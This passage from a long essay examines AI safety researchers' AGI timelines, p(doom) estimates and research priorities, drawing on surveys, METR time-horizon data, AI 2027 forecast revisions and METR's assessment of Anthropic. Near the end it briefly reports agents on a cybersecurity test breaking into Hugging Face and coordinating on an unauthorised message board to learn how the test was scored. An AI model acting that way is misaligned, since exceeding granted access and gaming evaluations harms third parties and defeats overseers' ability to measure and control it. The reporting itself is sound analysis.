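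Attendees with earlier dates tended to have a higher p(doom), but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the 50% date and p(doom) was −0.25, where −1 would mean a perfect downward line and 0 no linear relationship. About 6% of the variation in one belief (the square of the correlation) goes with variation in the other. With only 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.01, so there may be no relationship among such people in general.

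Who attends such a meeting could have hidden a stronger relationship. People who expect AGI late and think it will probably go well have little reason to work on existential risk. Their absence removes the cases that would strengthen a link between late timelines and low p(doom).

The organisers also asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various risks, and scored the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Misaligned AI takeover, the risk that most alignment research addresses, averaged −0.14. People whose 50% date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards giving it more resources, while people with later dates leaned clearly towards fewer.

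This is what one would expect if timelines influence priorities. It also fits Taylor and MacAskill's view that long timelines favour work on making the future better over work on preventing a takeover. But the same split could have arisen in other ways:

- People with shorter timelines had a slightly higher p(doom), and a high p(doom) is a reason to worry about misaligned AI whenever it arrives.
- People who already work on misalignment may follow the newest models more closely, and shorten their timelines as a result.
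- Attendees may have picked up both their timelines and their priorities from the people they work with.

A made-up example shows how colleagues could produce the whole pattern. Suppose 25 attendees come from one social circle, where 80% have short timelines and 80% want more spent on misalignment. Another 25 come from a circle where both figures are 20%. Within each circle, people with short and long timelines are equally likely to want more spending.

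| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| First circle: want more spending | 16 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| Second circle: want more spending | 1 of 5 | 4 of 20 |
| Both circles together | 17 of 25 (68%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

In a survey of all 50 people, those with short timelines would be more than twice as likely to want more spending, even though changing someone's timeline would not change their priorities.

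Surveying the same alignment researchers repeatedly could give better evidence of whether timelines influence priorities, because it would show whether their timelines change first. Even this might not settle the question, since a new model could shorten someone's timeline and make a new kind of experiment possible at the same time.

The question about resources is also only an indirect measure of which problems researchers choose. Attendees were judging what a whole community should do, and someone might want the field to spend less on misalignment but keep working on it themselves because they are good at it. A preference for more work on misalignment also doesn't show whether someone favors monitoring or theory.

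Answers to another question suggest that many leaders thought the greatest need was outside technical research. Attendees could choose up to three of 14 fields as the ones that most needed significantly more resources. Of the 58 who answered, 15%, or about nine people, chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three fields at random, about 21% would have chosen each one. The favourites were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

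The organisers reported no link between this ranking and timelines, so the ranking does not show that short timelines push people out of research and into politics. The question was also about where to add resources, so a person who thinks technical research is the most important field might still leave it off the list because it already gets more than the others.

### The complaint about an echo chamber

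A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to how the organisers had presented the results. The commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because of their views, told them to read memos by central figures in the same group, polled them, and then reported that leaders in AI safety agreed. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

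The complaint was mainly about AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This risk got the strongest support of any, averaging +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Several of the memos had argued for this.

One of the organisers agreed that the group was heavily selected, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk, and that some people had read the memos before answering. But the organiser thought many had probably answered before engaging with the memos. The organisers had picked out some memos at first, but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of their original choices got fewer votes than other memos. The organiser thought the effect was real but smaller than the commenter suggested.

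Nobody published the order in which people read the memos and answered the survey, so outsiders can't tell who is right about its size. People outside this meeting also worry about concentrated power. MIT Sloan describes a study in which experts gave their judgements over several rounds and named concentrated power among the five risks most likely to cause the most severe harms in the next five years. The experts may have meant something broader than a takeover.

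Other commenters were more concerned about who was missing. One listed five groups with distinct views on existential risk, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause, and academic machine learning. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five had been decently represented. Another commenter pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, so the dates are probably earlier than experts in general would give.

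These objections weaken the claim that the field's leaders agree on a timeline more than they weaken the difference between people with earlier and later dates, because the split among attendees can be real even if their average is wrong. The wording of the resources question is a bigger problem for the split. The first commenter suspected that some attendees had supported more resources for everything, while others had imagined a fixed budget and moved resources from one risk to another. If people with long timelines were more likely to imagine a fixed budget, part of the split would come from how they read the question.

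### Researchers misjudged one another's timelines

A 2024 survey suggests that alignment researchers don't always know what their colleagues expect. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop) reports how about 125 alignment researchers answered questions from AE Studio, a company that works on alignment. Respondents said how much they agreed with a series of statements, and then how much they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed.

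Most respondents did not expect AGI within the next five years, but they wrongly predicted that the community did. They made a similar mistake about superintelligence. Psychologists call this kind of error pluralistic ignorance.

Mistaken beliefs about other people's timelines could change what researchers work on even if nobody changes their own timeline. Suppose a researcher expects AGI in 12 years and has a good idea for a five-year project, but believes that funders and reviewers expect AGI within five years. The researcher proposes a two-year project instead. Colleagues take this as further evidence that everyone else expects AGI soon, and the field could end up following a timeline that few of its members hold.

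The same mistake could also push people the other way. A researcher who wants to do neglected work might conclude that plenty of people are already preparing for AGI within five years, and choose slower work instead. If many researchers did this, hardly anyone would be preparing for early AGI. Berg and colleagues had a similar concern. They thought that if most researchers believe AGI is more than five years away, it might be worth funding more "expedited" research in case it comes sooner.

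The respondents were much better at predicting one another's research priorities than their timelines. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical work on training and editing models, then getting AI to solve alignment, and finally theory. They knew that their colleagues ranked these areas in roughly the same order. This makes sense, because researchers can see what their colleagues publish, but have to guess at timelines, which people may mention only in conversation.

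Most of these researchers preferred evaluations to theory but did not expect AGI within five years, which suggests that something other than short timelines led to the preference. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability offer more direct, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. They have an interest in saying so, since AE Studio pursues neglected approaches that it expects would fall into the unpopular theory category.

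Timelines could still have mattered. Someone who gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving within five years doesn't expect it that soon, but has good reason to prefer work that would be ready by then. "More than five years" also includes six or eight years, which is still little time to develop a new theory. And people who wrongly thought their colleagues expected AGI soon might have considered quick work more promising as a result, for instance if they thought others would build on it.

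Hurry alone also can't explain the enthusiasm for interpretability, which should then have come well behind evaluations.

A direct test would be to compare the priorities of the respondents who did expect AGI within five years with everyone else's. AE Studio released the anonymised answers, so anyone can do this. A clear difference would be more informative than the fact that most people chose evaluations, but it would only show an association.

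The sample probably leans towards newcomers. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more, though 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. Newcomers may be unusually bad at judging what the field believes.

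The misjudgement may have faded since 2024, or become worse as public talk of short timelines grew. The summit survey doesn't show which happened, because attendees gave only their own dates. But only 22% of them gave AGI an even chance by 2030, so anyone in 2026 who assumed that most leaders in the field expected it within four years would have been wrong.

### How other AI researchers compare

AI researchers outside the alignment community tend to expect AGI later and worry about it less. Summit attendees gave a median date of 2033 for AGI and a median risk of 25%. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked similar but not identical questions, found 2047 for AI that can do "every task" and 5% for an extremely bad outcome.

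Some of this gap may exist because the surveys were run in different years. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for "every task" moved from 2060 to 2047, so similar researchers surveyed in 2026 might have given a much earlier date.

The repeated surveys also contain some useful evidence about the influence of timelines. Grace and colleagues asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority than it gets now, and can compare the answers across three years:

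| Year | 50% date for "every task" | Want AI safety research to have more priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 70% |

Support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points in the first period, when the forecast moved by one year, and by two points in the second, when the forecast moved by 13 years. If shorter timelines were the main reason for wanting more safety research, support should have risen more in the second period.

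This evidence is far from decisive. The respondents were different people each time, and only 167 of them answered the question about priorities in 2016. A new timeline may also take longer than a year to change someone's priorities, and a person can want society to fund safety research without deciding to do it themselves.

Grace and colleagues also asked about the worry that a highly advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. More than half of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Long timelines could explain this, but so could a belief that nobody yet knows how to make progress on the problem.

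The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues paid participants, hid most clues about the topic until people had agreed to take part, and found no sign that non-response had distorted the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a lot about when AI would become smarter than people, so few were likely to have had strong views to defend, but many may have been guessing. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund AI safety research, funded the work.

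O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for this kind of prediction. They think asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves little room for other concerns. In mid-2024 they instead asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in a survey from which they analysed 4,260 responses. Existential risk accounted for 3% of the answers, and alignment and control for another 4%. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%.

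These answers are compatible with the earlier survey. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction might still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which they are almost certain to see. People asked to name one worry give the first that comes to mind, whereas a probability estimate shows how seriously they take a danger someone else has raised.

Respondents' worries did differ depending on whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Half agreed that it was, and only about 5% of them were most worried about existential risk or alignment, though that was still more than the 1% of those who disagreed. People who didn't think AGI was inevitable were much more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). But asking whether AGI is inevitable isn't a good substitute for asking when it will arrive, since someone can think it's inevitable and expect it in 2100.

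O'Donovan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 authors to take their survey and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started it. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited.

Timelines may also be part of a larger set of beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two broad worldviews. One group saw future AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, that AI would have no goals of its own, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives such as self-preservation.

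Field also asked people to rate their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

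Safety researchers were more likely to think that current methods could lead to AGI. This belief could shorten someone's timeline and give them a reason to experiment on current models, since dangerous future models would resemble them. Short timelines and experimental work might therefore be linked because both follow from this belief.

The comparison rests on very few safety researchers. Field reports that they made up 9% of the sample, and their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the scores came from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

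Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature, because people who were less familiar with its concepts were also less concerned. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, in some cases an argument about the dangers of AI, and found no clear change in their views. This result suits the idea that worldviews are stable better than the idea that sceptics only lack information, although one short passage is a weak test.

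For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, almost the same time as the summit. The institute asked its panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others about AI that could outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

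Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Combining the medians gives an overall chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the unconditional 50% date in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people.

The gap between this panel and the summit can't be due to AI progress, since the surveys were only about two months apart. Some of it comes from wording, because the panel was predicting when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, which might be years after it first appeared. The definitions are also hard to compare, because the panel's AGI must beat very good professionals at desk work, while the summit's must also do most physical jobs.

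Still, it matters a great deal which group's dates a researcher uses to decide between the monitor and the theory. With equal leverage, on the summit's median dates, the theory has to be worth twice as much as the monitor to justify choosing it. On the panel's figures, the chance that AGI arrives before 2033 is below 20%, so the required ratio is at most 1.25.

The panel's experts don't share a timeline either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts across all questions to disagreement between people and about half to each person's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts still implied much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

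Asking people to predict what others will say can also cause confusion. Critics complained that the Forecasting Research Institute had misdescribed answers of this kind to a question about scenarios for AI progress. The institute then revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced it. Researchers who misjudge their colleagues' timelines may not be the only people who find it hard to separate what someone believes from what they guess others believe.

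### How far researchers agree on what to work on

Experts who work on AI safety and security seem to agree on the value of practical evaluation, although the best survey of their priorities was almost bound to favour it. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to rate research areas from a list of 105. The experts scored each area from 1 to 5 in two ways:

- Importance: whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage.
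- Tractability: whether an extra $10 million over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for how promising each area was. The table shows the area that came first and some others for comparison:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
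| Testing for deception, scheming and related behaviour | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Understanding how language models reason internally | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring. But the two-year limit favors quick work whatever the respondent's timeline. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 should still give a ten-year project a low tractability score. If the areas were ranked by importance alone, understanding how models reason would tie for first place, and controlling access would tie with testing for deception. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage long-term work. They also list several important but less tractable areas as long-term opportunities.

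Theory ranked near the bottom, but much of it was standard machine learning theory, such as why very large networks don't simply memorise their training data. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of how the experts would rate a theory of agents or of how networks represent goals.

The numbers are also fragile. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people, and about one in ten replied. Each area got about five ratings on average, and only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have dropped from first to sixth. The experts mostly rated areas they knew well, so the high ratings for evaluations may have come from specialists in evaluations.

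The five areas the experts agreed on most all involved evaluation, monitoring or detection. They disagreed more about hardware security, how to put safety measures into practice, and whether some foundational research was tractable. So they agreed more about testing models for dangerous behaviour than about what developers should do if they find it.

McLean's 17 interviews, from 2023 and early 2024, are more helpful for understanding why people prefer some kinds of work. Nine interviewees thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, and several preferred experiments for reasons that had little to do with timelines. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that purely theoretical projects had not worked well in the past and expected the same of current ones. Seven people thought the first human-level AI would be broadly similar to existing language models. Two of them would have focused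 on that possibility regardless of how likely it was, because nobody can run experiments on an AI from a future paradigm.

Cotra's preference for evaluations over interpretability did depend on time, as did Ben Cottier's wish to slow AI development so that researchers could try more approaches to alignment. Slowing development is a third response to a lack of time, besides doing quick research and betting on speculative research.

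The interviews can't show how common any of these reasons are. McLean picked people partly for their seniority and partly to cover a range of opinion, and counted only the views they happened to raise. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, and several interviewees criticised its theoretical work. Had more of its researchers been interviewed, the results would probably have included more support for theory.

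One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people in the field are "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". If so, even a researcher who honestly explains their choice of project may leave out the influence of other people's timelines.

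## How well the forecasts have held up

Evidence may still support a short timeline that a researcher picked up from colleagues. Most short timelines rest on measurements of how long a task AI can complete, how it scores on benchmarks, and how much it speeds up AI research. Forecasters have to add assumptions to get from these measurements to a date for AGI, and much of their disagreement is about those assumptions.

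### From measurements to dates

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

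METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, the pace has since risen to about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a task length that would count as AGI. The table starts from twelve hours in February 2026 and shows when AI would reach three possible lengths:

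| Task length | Doubling every seven months | Tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | Spring 2028 |
| Ten working years | Spring 2032 | Spring 2029 |

The same measurement can therefore support dates five years apart. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's test has few very long tasks and the best models now complete most of the test. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equivalent to about two years of progress at the slower pace or one year at the faster pace.

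It is also unclear whether any task length is enough. An AI might finish year-long projects that someone else specified and still be bad at deciding which projects are worth doing. The trend may not last, either. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace partly to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of their computing.

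Forecasting from benchmark scores requires a different assumption. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that researchers can compare models released years apart. A rising index shows that models are improving, but its points don't correspond to jobs, so forecasters have to guess the score at which a company could do without its staff.

The third kind of evidence, AI's effect on AI research, is closest to what many forecasters care about. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at leading AI companies twice as fast. He thought a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI once the speed-up reached about 20 times, and he expected the gain over normal speed to double every five months. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the speed-up would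 reach 20 times in May 2028.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would put the forecast at November 2027. Kokotajlo used five months partly because he was deferring to Greenblatt and to Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. His deference moved the forecast date about six months later.

### Where slower forecasters went wrong

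In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened on the 38 of 172 questions that now have known outcomes.

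One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
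| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. This weakens the case for dismissing short timelines because superforecasters have longer ones. But the four questions cover the same technology over the same three years, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

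The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. This somewhat supports basing AI timelines on trends instead of experts' intuitions, although the rule did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

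Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both in the alignment community, had disagreed about the same olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put AI's chance of success at roughly 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at roughly 16%. Christiano worked out in advance how the result should affect someone who had trusted them equally. If AI succeeded, that person should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano (16% divided by 8%). If AI failed, they should trust Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92% divided by 84%). The result therefore favored Yudkowsky considerably, though Christiano had added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable not to read much into it.

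AI has since gone beyond school competitions. By July 2026 it had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, the result that Ord called impressive.

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case for AI. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train models on millions of attempts without asking a person which ones worked. Alignment research and most jobs have few such checks. The mathematics results are strong evidence that forecasters who expected slower progress underestimated AI's ability to reason, but weaker evidence about when AI will be able to run a company or choose a research agenda.

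### How the *AI 2027* dates moved

Forecasters who expected AGI soon have also made errors. In about 2017, some researchers wondered whether they had time to finish a PhD before AGI arrived, and they had more than enough. *AI 2027* is a better test because it contains so many numerical forecasts.

Even when they released it in April 2025, 2027 was not their median. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The forecasts have changed several times since:

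| Date of forecast | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo) | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo) | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo) | End of 2029 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all the authors) | 2027 |

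The rows aren't strictly comparable because the milestones differ. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. So the estimates have moved earlier by more than the difference in years. In April Kokotajlo expected the easier milestone in 2028, and by November he expected the harder one in 2027.

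These changes took less time than most research projects. Someone who began a two-year project in August 2025, relying on Kokotajlo's median, would have expected to finish more than two years before AGI. Fifteen months later, Kokotajlo was predicting that AI would be able to replace the researcher at about the time the project was due to end.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 75%, something the AI 2027 scenario placed a year after publication would take sixteen months. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

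That is a respectable result for such an aggressive forecast. The forecasters who expected fast progress were closer than the superforecasters were with their 2.3% for an olympiad gold. However, the authors graded their own forecast, and the pace they calculated depended on which predictions they counted and how they averaged them.

The newest forecasts will be harder to grade because, since August, the group has forecast what will happen if AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, that won't show the forecast was wrong. That condition makes sense for people who are calling for a slowdown, but it also lets them explain a missed forecast in a way they couldn't in 2025.

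### The dispute over the 2025 model

The most detailed criticism of the model behind *AI 2027* is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a computational physicist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum. It covers the model's assumptions and code, and much of it concerns a "superexponential" curve for time horizons, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

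Choosing a curve like this largely settles the forecast before the modeller adds any data, so the choice needs a good reason. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, so AI would reach tasks of any length within six years, whether it started from five hours or five seconds.

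Lifland checked the article for errors before publication, and titotal praised the authors for being open to criticism. They had released an improved model earlier that month, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. The authors replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see where their numbers came from and criticise them.

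Publishing the model did have that effect, but being the least bad model doesn't make it good enough to act on. titotal objected most to "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". One reader of the exchange asked which less shoddy models people should use instead. The question is fair, because someone who ignores every model and starts a ten-year project is also relying on a timeline, though an unwritten one.

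Events since then have supported each side in turn. Growth in time horizons has sped up, as it would on a superexponential curve, but a temporary surge in reinforcement learning would have produced the same pattern so far. Lifland distrusted the 2025 model enough to set his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, although the model's output was December 2028. In August 2026, he wrote that 2030 now looked more right. Less than three months later, he and his co-authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would make even the model's date too late.

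### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main reason for the November change was a study by METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates:

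| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which fits the table, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their August models had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

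All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

An outcome that a model gave a 4% chance may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. With the estimate of 1.4 times and the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.3. That is at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public numbers are therefore compatible with a big surprise or with almost none, depending on which models METR includes. METR suggested that the gap might exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

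METR had evidence beyond the index. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Readers therefore have to defer to METR on the most important part of the case. That is much better than deferring to a rumour, because METR took no payment from Anthropic, had access that others lacked and disclosed where the redactions were. But every researcher who shortens their timelines after reading the assessment relies on the same few people's interpretation of the same data.

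Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the finding implies a very large effect on individual researchers. The argument in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes roughly like this:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If software supplied between half and two thirds of the old rate, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
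2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour has to go up by the square of the improvement, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. METR's own work gives a reason to be careful with such reports. In a 2025 trial, summarised in *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but couldn't get reliable data, partly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the company's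 staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The tools have improved a great deal since the 2025 trial, so people may well be faster now but still misjudge by how much.

The assessment covers one company, and much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) says it's unclear how far the result applies to messier work, but still considers the central finding significant. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

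Anthropic's own announcement is easy to misread as confirmation. Under the company's safety policy, AI counts as having dramatically accelerated progress if the company sees capabilities improving, or *expects* them to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a public share offering that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

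The announcement is therefore partly another forecast, made by people who know more than outsiders but were also about to sell shares. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is clearer about the past. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

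In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the assessment seriously but does not adopt the new dates, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier because the AI companies had been saying much the same thing. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

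If Mowshowitz is right, many people responded less to new information than to hearing it from a source they trusted. Giving that source more weight can be sensible when the other source has something to sell. But it also means the community's timelines can change suddenly without an equally sudden change in the evidence.

### Why estimates of doom are harder to test

People can find out fairly quickly if a timeline is wrong. Somebody who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can say what AI should be able to do by next spring, and other people can check. Estimates of extinction risk have no comparable record. If a catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts, and if none has happened by 2040, someone with a p(doom) of 20% would have thought that the most likely outcome anyway.

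In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy about the next three years and their beliefs about long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero. A good score in the tournament is therefore not a reason to trust someone's p(doom). Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so the result doesn't show that understanding AI is useless for judging its dangers.

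The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader objection in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that people forecasting extinction by AI have only their own judgement to go on, and that a number makes this judgement look more precise than it is. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory. They also doubt that skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to very rare ones.

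Their argument is persuasive against a government that restricts people's freedom because a survey produced a median of 5%, but less so against a researcher choosing a project. Earlier that year, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had defended such probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* as a convenient way to state how likely something seems, even when they are based on little information. Anyone who spends a career on preventing an AI takeover has implicitly judged that the risk isn't negligible, even if they decline to give a number.

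Observed misbehaviour by AI systems might be a reason to update such a judgement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after communicating on a message board they weren't supposed to have. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

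How far an incident like this should move somebody's p(doom) depends on how much more likely it is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that will be fine. Starting from a p(doom) of 10%:

| How likely the incident is if catastrophe is coming, compared with if it isn't | New p(doom) |
|---|---|
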